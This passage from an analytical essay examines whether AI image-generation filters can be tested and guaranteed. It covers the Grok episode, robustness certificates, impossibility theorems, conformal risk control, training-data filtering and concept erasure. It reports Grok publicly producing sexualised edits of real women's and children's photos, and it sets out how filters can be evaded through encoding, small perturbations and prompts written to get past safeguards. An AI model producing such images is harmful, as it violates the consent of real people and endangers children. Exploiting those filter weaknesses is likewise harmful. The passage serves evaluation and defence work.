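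Once the Board took the case, everyone involved agreed that the removal was wrong, so it was an error and not a difference of opinion. This was less obvious to the user because the removal notice cited only Instagram's own guidelines, which listed exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but didn't mention breast-cancer awareness. Someone who checked the removal against those guidelines could reasonably have called it correct.

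Facebook restored the post in early December, after the October awareness campaign had ended. The Oversight Board recommended that the company let users appeal automated nudity decisions to a person and regularly check a representative sample of automated removals. Regular sampling could show how common such errors are, which a single case can't.

### Counting Grok's "sexualised" images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Several governments opened investigations.

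Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised varied widely. The Times estimated at least 41%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated 65%, and TechSpot reported an earlier calculation of 85%.

Chance can't explain the gap between the Times and CCDH estimates. The CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and a sample that large has a margin of error below one percentage point. The two organisations looked at slightly different dates and counted different things. The Times counted only images of women. It used one AI model to find the women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in a sexual position,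 in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual, so a plain picture of a man in swimming trunks would count.

Both counts relied on AI classifiers, so their errors affect the estimates of how badly Grok's safeguards failed. The Times article links to OpenAI's moderation service, which was probably the model that judged sexual content. If it was, its recall on the Grok images must have been well above the 30.4% that the CERTH researchers measured, because a tool that catches 30% of sexual images and makes almost no false positives can't flag 41% of a collection. Either the Grok images were easier to recognise or the reporters used a lower threshold.

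The main complaint about many of the adult images was that the people pictured hadn't consented, not that viewers found the images sexual. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under an altered picture of herself. Consent was also what mattered in the newer obscenity prosecutions. The finished image doesn't show whether the person consented, so a filter would also have to check the request to see whether the user had supplied a photograph of somebody else and asked for her clothes to be changed.

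In mid-January, X announced that it would no longer let people prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This rule is easier to check than one against "sexualised" images, because people mostly agree on what a bikini is. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The pictures of one-piece suits would still count as sexualised under the CCDH's definition, so whether releasing them was an error depends on which rule one applies.

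Forbidden images were common enough here for most of a filter's blocks to be correct. If 65% of Grok's images were forbidden, a filter with Rekognition's error rates on the CERTH images would have been correct in about 96% of its blocks. X could have stopped most of the forbidden images with an ordinary, rather mediocre tool if it had been willing to treat them as forbidden.

The images of children leave less room for dispute about definitions. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one of them, in which someone had used Grok to turn a schoolgirl's selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. People who argue about swimwear on adults would hardly defend that, and X professed zero tolerance for child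 sexual exploitation. The picture was still online on January 15, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample.

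## What can be proved about such a filter?

Test results describe outputs that somebody has already checked. An operator needs a further argument to promise anything about future outputs, except for promises about how decisions are made, which the operator can simply keep. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out what such arguments can establish. Most of the arguments are about the filter or its labels and involve viewers only indirectly.

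### A promise about every viewer

Suppose an operator promises that no viewer will ever see sexual content in anything its generator releases. Take a harmless picture in which each viewer has a probability *p* of seeing such content anyway. If viewers respond independently, the probability that at least one of *n* viewers sees it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and 500 viewers, the chance of at least one sighting is about 99.3%, the same as for the crude fake under the EU's deepfake definition. A rate of 1% is low compared with the false-alarm rates for faces, though nobody has measured the rate for sexual content. *p* would have to be about one in 20 million to keep the chance of any sighting among a million viewers below 5%. No test could establish that in advance, because about 58 million people, far more than the audience, would have to look at the picture and see nothing forbidden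 in it.

To keep the promise, the filter would have to block every picture in which anybody might have a false sighting, which is almost every picture. People found plenty to draw in white noise when Göbel and colleagues asked them to, and Goldiamond and Hawkins got people to report words on blank displays. Hardly anybody will see a naked body in a clear photograph of a teapot, but the promise requires *p* to be exactly zero, even for people who hallucinate and people whose friends have told them where to look.

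The calculation assumed that viewers respond independently, but their responses are correlated because they are all looking at the same picture. Suppose that one harmless picture in ten contains a shape that gives each viewer a 10% chance of a false sighting, and that the other nine cause no false sightings. The average chance is still 1%, but now only about 10% of pictures produce any sighting among 500 viewers. The average is five sightings per picture in both cases, but here they all occur in the pictures with the shape, which get about 50 each.

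This helps a filter, which can block the pictures with the shape and release the rest. Villani and Maiello found agreement between observers, which suggests that real pictures differ in this way. But the operator still can't promise that nobody will see anything in the rest.

The promise is less absurd if a picture is forbidden only when a minimum share of viewers, say 10%, see sexual content in it, because a false sighting by one viewer in a hundred then doesn't matter. But a worst-case guarantee would still have to cover every possible picture. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the number of different images of that size has more than 362,000 digits. Since no panel could look at them all, a proof would need a mathematical description of how viewers respond, and it would be only as reliable as that description.

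### Certificates for small changes

Computer scientists can give one worst-case guarantee for image classifiers, called a robustness certificate. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for every image within a certain distance of a given one. The distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to get a certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) credits the version described here to Cohen and colleagues in 2019. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* a lower bound, above one half, on the probability of that answer. No change smaller than

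*R* = σ × z(*p*)

can then alter the result, where z is the function used above to calculate *d′*. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 90%, *R* is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows someone to change a single value by almost two thirds of its range, or all 150,528 values by about 0.17% of it.

Because the program estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate could be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certificates are typically wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but that certifying each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of classifier runs. Its method avoids sampling by limiting how fast the classifier's output can change as the pixels change, and it works for models with a billion parameters.

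Certificates suit filters that look for copies of known images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses smoothing to guarantee that if such a filter matches a picture to a reference image, it will still match the picture after any change within the certified radius. An operator can therefore extend a ban on exact copies to slightly altered ones, and the ban doesn't depend on who views them.

When a category is defined by what viewers see, a certificate guarantees that the filter's answer stays the same after a small change to an image, but people's answers may still change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the classifier had a certificate that its answer was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed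 by up to 0.4. When the researchers altered digits by hand within that limit, 88% of the results looked like a different digit to most people, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. The certificates were still valid, since they guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original answer.

A change of 0.4 per pixel is large, and digits are simple. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals by a distance of 30 or less, roughly 8% of the range per value. They showed each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked people which of nine kinds of animal it contained. At distance 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers altered a picture to look like a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.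 Random changes of that size hardly affect people, so pixel distance is a poor measure of what viewers will notice.

The 0.64 in the example is far less than 30, so a certificate that small may be harmless as well as weak. A wider certificate would also cover changes that people can see. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) points out that a line drawing laid over a photograph can be a small change in pixels but carry a lot of meaning. If the lines spell a slur, a filter whose certificate covers that distance is guaranteed to miss it. People's answers are not robust to small changes, so a filter that agreed with people wouldn't be either.

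Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a replacement for pixel distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because anyone who had such a distance could classify an image by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour. In their lecture notes, *Lecture 18*, Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) also mention that stickers or different lighting can change a picture of a stop sign by a large pixel distance without changing its meaning.

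### Judging meaning

Text raises further difficulties because it can contain programs and coded messages. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a filter as a function that leaves a string unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted string. They ask whether any program can compute this function when the permitted set depends on what the strings mean.

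Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a classical result about properties of what a computer program does when it runs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property. So if a generator can write programs, no filter can sort all of them correctly into harmful and harmless.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real outputs have limited length and real computers have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. It doesn't apply to images of a fixed size either, because there are finitely many of them and a list could in principle record the verdict on each one, although nobody could compile it.

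Their other theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible way the user asks for, that forbidden content is still forbidden after rewriting if the recipient can recover it, and that the filter cannot determine which rewritings the recipient can reverse. Any harmless-looking output could then be a rewritten forbidden one, so a consistent rule would have to forbid everything or permit everything. The conclusion is this broad because the assumptions allow for a recipient who can reverse any rewriting, which no real user can do. The theorem doesn't apply to an operator who only wants to block what ordinary readers would understand.

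In this theorem, whether an output is forbidden depends partly on the recipient, somewhat as the obscenity of "Louie Louie" depended on who had read the typed sheet. But Glukhov and colleagues assume it is already settled which content is forbidden once somebody has recovered it. People who disagree about the secretary on the table can all see the whole picture, so decoding would not resolve their disagreement.

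### Filters with limited computing time

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can pick out harmful user requests. For the proof, they assume that certain cryptographic puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, even for many computers working in parallel.

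Their theorem about output filters is that, for any model, there are a measure of harm and a second model with a similar running time such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from harmless outputs of the first. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model it guards. The filter fails because it has less computing time than the outside world, where the harm eventually appears.

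The theorem about requests is an existence result. Gluch and colleagues stress that it involves a specially constructed malicious model and doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack. The theorem about outputs has the same form, and its measure of harm is also specially constructed. It therefore rules out a general-purpose filter that would be certain to work for every model and every kind of harm, but it doesn't show that filters must fail on explicit images from an ordinary generator. The title of an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), states a much broader conclusion, which the theorems alone don't establish.

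Ball and colleagues observe that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A person can usually judge in about a second whether a picture looks sexual.

They also tested two small text filters on three models that other developers had adapted to answer harmful questions. The filters let through between 59% and 90% of the answers to hostile prompts. This is a poor result, but it doesn't test the theorem, and the percentages include any harmless answers.

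Their setting resembles a viewer-defined category in one respect. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm when the system is in use, although the filter's makers may have had examples of harmful and harmless outputs to train it on. Similarly, a filter for suggestive images can be trained on labels from past viewers but can't consult future ones. But their measure of harm gives each output one fixed value, whereas whether an image is suggestive can depend on who is looking. More computing time may improve predictions of what each viewer will see, but someone still has to decide which viewers the filter should consider.

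### What a sample can prove

Statistical guarantees are weaker but achievable. For the simplest one, an operator draws forbidden outputs at random, runs the filter on them and counts the misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding no misses among *n* outputs is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which is just under 5% when *m* is 1% and *n* is 299. An operator who finds no misses in 299 forbidden outputs can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Allowing for one miss raises the required sample to 473.

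If one output in 1,000 is forbidden, operators would have to check about 299,000 randomly sampled outputs from ordinary traffic to find 299 forbidden ones. They can save effort by writing prompts designed to produce forbidden images, but then the bound applies only to images from prompts like those.

Somebody also has to establish that each output is forbidden, which for a viewer-defined category means estimating its viewer share. To get within *e* of the true share *s* with 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation requires

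*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *e*²

viewers, which is largest when *s* is one half. For a margin of five percentage points, that is 385 viewers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds exactly for every share and every sample size. It limits the chance of a larger error to 2 × exp(−2*ne*²), and getting this below 5% takes 738 viewers. The normal approximation is very good here, so 385 is enough in practice. The image ratings that Rastogi and colleagues analysed had about 32 viewers per image, which gives a margin of about 17 points.

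Asking 385 people about each of 299 images takes about 115,000 judgments, and about 15 of the estimates would still be off by more than five points. Getting all 299 within five points, with 95% confidence, would take 1,878 viewers per image by Hoeffding's inequality. Most images don't need this much precision. If the required share is 50% and the first 30 viewers all find an image harmless, it is almost certainly permitted, and the operator can spend the money on images closer to the threshold.

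These figures also depend on the viewers being a random sample of the group the rule specifies. Adding volunteers narrows the margin of error but doesn't make them typical of that group.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The calculation so far applies only to a threshold fixed before testing. It becomes invalid if the operator tries many thresholds on the same images and keeps the one that looks best. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing a threshold from data with a guarantee.

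Let *L*ᵢ(λ) be the loss on item *i* when the filter's strictness is λ, let *B* be the largest possible loss, and let α be the target. The operator tries the filter on *n* calibration items and picks the least strict setting for which

(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

If the items are forbidden images and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then *B* is 1 and the condition becomes

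(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration images and a target of 2%, misses + 1 cannot exceed 20, so the rule allows at most 19 misses. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and blocks everything that scores at least as high as the 20th. The 19 images below it are the misses.

This works because the next forbidden image, if it comes from the same source in the same way as the 999 calibration images, is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks when they are all ordered by score. The filter misses it only if it scores below the 20th-lowest calibration image, which puts it among the 20 lowest of the 1,000. The chance of that is at most 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The extra 1 in the formula comes from counting the new image as a miss before anyone has seen it.

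The argument holds even if the classifier is poor, provided that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, and that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a program that marks polyps in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% on average.

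With a bad classifier, meeting the guarantee means blocking many permitted images, and even a fairly good one can have this problem. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if OpenAI's moderation service used a threshold that missed only 2% of the self-harm images in the CERTH test, it would block about 39% of the permitted images.

The 2% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. If no two images have the same score, the true miss rate will be between about 1.2% and 2.9% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 2% for nearly half of them. An operator who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses fewer than 2% can allow at most 12 misses among the 999. A guarantee about the average needs less data than one about a particular threshold. For a target of 1%,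 99 images without a miss are enough to guarantee the average, but 95% confidence in the threshold requires 299.

Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that their rule can fail badly when making the filter stricter sometimes increases the loss, as happens if the loss counts wrongly blocked images as well as misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the procedure's choice of setting is stable enough under small changes to the data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid rule of this kind, but it still assumes exchangeable items.

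### What the loss measures

The mathematics works for any loss that meets these conditions, even one unrelated to viewers. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies an upper limit on the "safety risk" of a language model's answers, defined as one minus the score that a moderation model gives to the label "safe". If the moderation model can't detect hidden slurs, answers full of them could be certified as low risk.

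*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) applies the same mathematics to recommendations, using data from the Chinese video service Kuaishou, where users can press a button to reject a video. The loss is based on what viewers did, but it treats a user who hates a video and scrolls on without pressing the button as satisfied.

An operator could do something similar for suggestive images by recruiting a new random viewer for each calibration image and counting a loss whenever the filter releases an image that its viewer finds suggestive. This avoids estimating viewer shares. The guarantee would be that, on average, at most 2% of viewings result in a viewer being shown an image they find suggestive. But the rate could be much higher for some groups. If a group makes up 4% of viewers, its members could find half of the images they see suggestive while everybody else finds none suggestive, and the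 average would still be 2%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several losses at once, so the operator could make the promise to each group separately. The method finds the setting each group needs and uses the strictest, as a website must when it has to satisfy both Ashford and Benton. It protects only the groups that someone has listed.

### How the promise fails

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. Suppose the company updates its generator, and a tenth of the forbidden images now come in a style the filter always misses. The miss rate could rise to 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. More generally, let *d* be the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new populations. If the calibration images are independent draws from the old population, the average miss rate for a new image can't exceed 2% + *d*. That limit is reassuring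 when *d* is small, but the operator rarely knows *d*, especially for a style nobody has used yet.

If only the mix of images has changed, and the operator knows how it has changed, the operator can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration images of the kinds that have become more common. This repair assumes that viewers respond to each image as they did before. It doesn't help when a filter calibrated on American adults is used in a product for Indonesian teenagers, because the same image may now have a different viewer share.

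Hints cause the same problem even with no new viewers, as the linen experiment showed. A caption added after release does not change the picture's score. The operator would have to calibrate with captions like those people will add, but nobody can list them in advance.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) applies conformal thresholds to a machine's proposed actions. It also mentions an adaptive version that limits the long-run average error instead, by adjusting the threshold as errors are found. To use it, a moderation filter would need a steady supply of verdicts on the images it had released. Complaints are a poor substitute because many people who object to an image never report it.

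A guarantee on the average miss rate can hold while a user still gets a forbidden image through by making many attempts. If the filter misses 2% of forbidden images independently, a user who produces 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, and the image that then circulates is one the filter missed. If the user also learns from each refusal what to try next, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, and the guarantee no longer applies.

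### Labels that hide disagreement

Even with the right images and viewers, the guarantee can be about the wrong labels. Suppose that 40% of viewers find each of 1,000 images suggestive, and that the operator labels each image by majority vote of a large panel. Every image is labeled "fine", so a filter that releases all 1,000 makes no errors against these labels. If the operator has promised that viewers will rarely see anything they find suggestive, the filter breaks that promise, and calibrating it against majority labels does not reveal this.

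Stutz, Roy and colleagues measured this effect in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), using photographs of skin conditions about which dermatologists often disagreed. Their classifier returned a set of possible diagnoses for each photograph. They treated the diagnosis the dermatologists most favored as the right answer and calibrated the classifier so that the set would contain it 72% of the time. The classifier fell short of that target by about 10% on average when measured against the full range of the dermatologists' opinions.

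Their remedy is to draw calibration labels at random in proportion to the experts' answers, so that an image on which experts split 60 to 40 gets the minority's label 40% of the time. With one draw per image, the original guarantee holds for the experts' opinions as the researchers combine them, but information is wasted and the result varies from draw to draw. Using several draws per image makes the result steadier, but the proven limit on the error doubles, so a 2% target guarantees only 4%. In their experiments, the error still stayed close to the target.

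Later work removes the factor of two. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the averages in the proof with a different statistic and gets the full guarantee using all the labels. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), which studies galaxies whose type astronomers disagree about, keeps an answer if any of the draws supports it. This also restores the guarantee but leaves more answers in the set. A filter that used this method could rule out "suggestive" for fewer images, so it would have to block more of them.

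A model's own uncertainty is an imperfect sign that people disagree about a case. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on four collections of posts that people had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and similar qualities. The models did become less certain as raters disagreed more. But when a model gave an answer that no rater had given, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. The larger models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

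For a rule with a required share, the most useful guarantee is about the share of viewers. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes a method, also from Stutz and colleagues, that predicts a region for the whole spread of opinion. A filter might predict that between 35% and 60% of viewers will find an image suggestive, and its ranges might contain the true share for 98% of images. If the required share is 50%, the filter blocks this image and releases only those whose whole range is below 50%. At most 2% of all images can then be both forbidden and released.

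In practice, the "true" shares used for calibration come from panels of limited size, so they are noisy. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) notes that the guarantee then covers only the noisy shares, unless the noise can be bounded and the ranges widened to match. A target of "2% of all images" is also too loose when forbidden images are rare. If only one image in 1,000 is forbidden, a filter that releases everything has an error rate of just 0.1%. The operator would have to calibrate on forbidden images alone, or aim for an error rate far below one in 1,000, which takes thousands of calibration images with well-measured viewer shares.

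## Can the rule or the procedure be changed so that a guarantee is possible?

A statistical guarantee about viewers takes thousands of judgments and stops holding when the viewers change. An operator can depend less on viewers by rewriting the rule, limiting what the generator can make, or promising something about its own decisions instead of about the pictures.

### Listing what a picture may not show

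The *Miller* test covers only sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, so a jury can't condemn a film merely because it offends people. A company can go further and ignore viewers' reactions altogether, as researchers who test image generators often do. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) counts an image as unsafe if NudeNet, a program that finds body parts in pictures, detects exposed buttocks, female breasts, an anus, or male or female genitals. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, and the cut-off is 0.2.

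A filter can perfectly enforce a rule against images with a NudeNet score above 0.2, because having such a score is a formal property. People have to judge whether an image really shows a breast, but they rarely disagree, so testing takes fewer judgments. If three people can settle what an image shows, testing a filter on 299 forbidden images takes about 900 judgments instead of 115,000.

But a list can pick out the wrong pictures. Suppose an operator wants to stop images that most adults find sexual, and does so by banning those five body parts. The rule would block the Brazilian breast-cancer poster because it shows nipples, though hardly anyone would find it sexual. It would presumably allow the picture of the secretary on the table, since raters objected to her pose and a stereotype rather than nudity, even though "sexual" was the label they chose most often. The operator could exempt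 medical pictures and ban provocative poses, but then somebody would have to judge what a picture is for, and "provocative" depends on the viewer as much as "suggestive" does.

Adding more body parts to the list doesn't solve this. In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way of suppressing sexual content in the image generator Qwen-Image, using a NudeNet list that also included male breasts, feet, armpits and bellies. Their percentages correspond to 92 detected body parts without the method and 35 with it, a fall of 62%. But 21 of the remaining 35 were feet, armpits and bellies. If we count only the body parts on the shorter list, the number falls from 48 to 14, or 71%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explicitness depends on context and that people may not consider feet or buttocks explicit.

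An operator could also use a list as *Miller* does, as a condition that a picture must meet before viewers' reactions matter. The operator could then guarantee that, apart from detection errors, the filter won't block a picture with none of the listed features. The filter would also allow the breast-cancer poster, because viewers wouldn't find it sexual. The drawback is that it would always allow the picture of the secretary, whatever viewers think of her.

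### Judging the request

A list does not take into account why someone wanted the picture. The law in *Williams* and Minnesota's election law both depend partly on what a person knew or intended. An operator could similarly forbid any picture that a user intends to be sexual or hateful, regardless of what viewers see in it.

A court can establish intent from messages, testimony and conduct, but a filter often has only a line or two of text, which may reveal little. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an automated classifier found moral language in only 7% of the prompts written to sound harmless, compared with 24% of raters' comments on the results. One of these prompts was "Red paint over man sleeping", which somebody planning a scene about a practical joke could also type.

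Zhang and colleagues tested a list of forbidden words, the crudest way to classify requests, on four collections of prompts written to produce sexual images. On three of them, the list reduced detected sexual content by less than 4%, because such prompts often convey their meaning through words that are ambiguous on their own. The reduction was 68% on the fourth, where the prompts mostly string explicit words together. A good language model would classify requests far better than a word list, but it can't distinguish between two users who type the same sentence for different reasons.

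Harmless prompts can also produce flagged images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave several versions of an image generator 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 hostile ones. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged about 1% of the images from harmless prompts. It flagged 18.3% of the images that hostile prompts produced from a version trained without any images LlavaGuard considered unsafe. At these rates, if 99% of requests are innocent, 10,000 requests would produce about 99 flagged images from innocent users and 18 from hostile ones. Friedrich and colleagues think the 1% is mostly classifier error, so many of the 99 may be harmless. An operator that penalised users for every flagged image would still mostly penalise innocent people.

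The operator can avoid this by deciding separately about the picture and the user. It could block the picture whatever the user intended, generate another from the same request, and count the incident against the account only if the request shows bad intent. The operator could then make a fairly strong promise that users won't lose their accounts over pictures they didn't ask for. That promise doesn't cover what other people will see in a picture, because the picture can circulate without the request that explains it.

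### Restricting the generator

If a generator can't draw something, the filter doesn't have to catch it. The obvious method is to remove unsafe images from the training data. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of generator separately on different collections, most of them made up of AI-generated images. The table gives the share of images that LlavaGuard flagged across all 10,000 prompts, 90% of them hostile.

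| Training images | Flagged outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the collection as found) | 20.6% |
| None unsafe according to LlavaGuard | 16.6% |
| None unsafe according to any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| None unsafe according to LlavaGuard, real images from the web | 23.1% |

Removing the unsafe images helped, with no measurable loss of quality, but most of the flagged outputs remained. Friedrich and colleagues think the generator can combine separately safe parts into unsafe pictures. They report that filtering lowers the rate of flagged outputs on hostile prompts by about ten percentage points, but that comparison starts from a collection they had deliberately made worse. For the original collection, filtering lowers the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%.

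Replacing the component that interprets the request with one trained for safety lowered the overall rate to 9.6%. But further training the LlavaGuard-filtered version on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. An operator that cleans its training data therefore has to retest the generator after every later round of training.

Filtering the training data made the most difference for nudity and sexual content. The rates for hate and self-harm were not significantly related to the share of unsafe training images. A generator may need examples to draw a naked body convincingly, while a humiliating scene can consist of ordinary people and objects. If so, filtering works best for the categories that a list of visible properties already handles fairly well.

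Another method, concept erasure, edits a trained generator to stop it from producing a named thing. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure techniques on Stable Diffusion, an older but widely used generator, using 5,056 prompts about everyday objects. Before editing, about 92% of images showed the object in the prompt. Afterwards, 23% to 35% still showed an object meant to be erased, and only 53% to 68% showed an object meant to be kept. Erasing "vehicle" often left the generator able to draw a car. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch beside a potted plant could produce a blue plant. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that erasing one narrow concept can weaken similar ones.

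"Suggestive" is probably harder to erase than "vehicle" because it doesn't name a kind of object. The generator would have to lose the ability to produce certain combinations of pose, clothing and expression, but still be able to produce each pose, garment and expression in other pictures.

Zhang and colleagues' method leaves the generator unedited. While an image is forming, the method measures how strongly different parts of the generator respond to each word of the request. It compares these responses with those recorded for risky and safe words, then weakens the influence of words that resemble the risky ones. On a recent generator, FLUX, this cut NudeNet detections by 54%, compared with 39% for an earlier method designed for such generators. Making an image took 8.2 seconds instead of 5.8.

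Zhang and colleagues also asked three people to rate images generated from 100 sexual prompts on a scale from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (clearly explicit). The average rating fell from 3.70 to 2.39, so viewers still saw a fair amount of sexual content. On prompts written to get around safeguards, between 28% and 69% of the detected content remained. Restrictions like these can greatly reduce what a filter has to catch, but none has a proven limit on what gets through.

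### Near access-freeness

Copyright law suggests a way to get a proven limit. In the United States, a copyright holder must show that the copier had access to the work and that the copy is substantially similar to it. Similarity can depend on viewers as much as suggestiveness does. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) cites a federal appeals court's test of whether "the ordinary, reasonable audience" would find the two works similar. Access, however, depends on how the copy was made, not on what viewers see in it.

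Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based a guarantee on access. For each copyrighted work *C*, imagine a "safe" generator that never had access to *C*. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the real generator answers request *x* with picture *y*, and safe(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the safe one. In the strict version of the definition, the real generator is *k*-near access-free if, for every work, request and picture,

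*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(*y* | *x*).

Adding this up over all the pictures that resemble *C* shows that the real generator's chance of producing one of them is at most 2ᵏ times the safe generator's. If *k* is 10 and the safe generator has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing one by accident, the real generator's chance is at most about one in a billion.

The inequality holds for any set of pictures, including the set that at least half of Ohio adults would take for a copy of *C*. It therefore limits the probability of a picture from that set without anyone having to define resemblance or consult a viewer.

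To build such a generator, the operator can divide the training data so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half. The operator trains a generator on each half, then combines them by making the probability of every picture proportional to the lower of the two generators' probabilities. If one generator has memorised a work, the other has almost no chance of producing it, so the combined generator hardly ever does. The value of *k* for a request depends on how much the two generators' outputs overlap. If they overlap by half, *k* is at most 1.

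The same guarantee would be nearly useless for "suggestive". The natural safe generator is one trained without suggestive images. The best available stand-in is the LlavaGuard-filtered version that Friedrich and colleagues trained, and it still produced flagged images for 18.3% of hostile prompts. With *k* at 1 the limit would be about 37%, and with *k* at 3 it would exceed 100%. The guarantee is more useful against copying because a copy has to match many details that nobody would reproduce by chance, while a generator can produce a suggestive picture in countless ways.

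A ban on a particular person's likeness fits better, if the operator can keep that person's pictures out of the safe generator's training data. But it would not have helped the women whose photographs users gave to Grok, because the safe generator can copy a photograph in the request, and the inequality then allows the real generator to do the same.

Even for copyright, the guarantee is disputed. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such conditions forbid too much and too little. Copyright law lets people borrow ideas and facts from a protected work, and sometimes quote or parody it, but a generator that must stay close to one that never saw the work may be unable to do these things. The conditions can also allow copying, because a generator that never saw a novel may have seen another book that copied passages from it. The paper also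 points out that a generator that ignores its training data and always produces the same original picture can fail the conditions, because the safe generators would rarely produce that picture.

Cohen agrees that no formula can capture all of copyright law but thinks Vyas and colleagues never claimed that one could. He thinks an overly strict condition can still be useful if meeting it is enough to prevent infringement, but he objects that near access-freeness isn't enough. Suppose two generators, each trained on half the data, store their works by subject and return a stored work whenever a request describes its ideas. The generator that has the work gives every other output a probability of zero, while the other generator gives every output at least a small probability. Taking the lower probability for each output leaves only the copyrighted work, so the combined generator produces it every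 time. The theorem still holds, but *k* is so large for that request that the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Cohen also shows that a user can extract a whole training set through many requests, even when *k* is small for each one.

These are specially constructed generators, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. He proposes a different guarantee, for users who aren't trying to copy. Let β be the highest chance that a user would copy a work by accident with a generator trained without access to it. Cohen requires a form of training called differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect the generator, and a data set in which no two items derive from the same copyrighted work. The user's chance of copying is then at most roughly

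*e*^ε × *N* × β,

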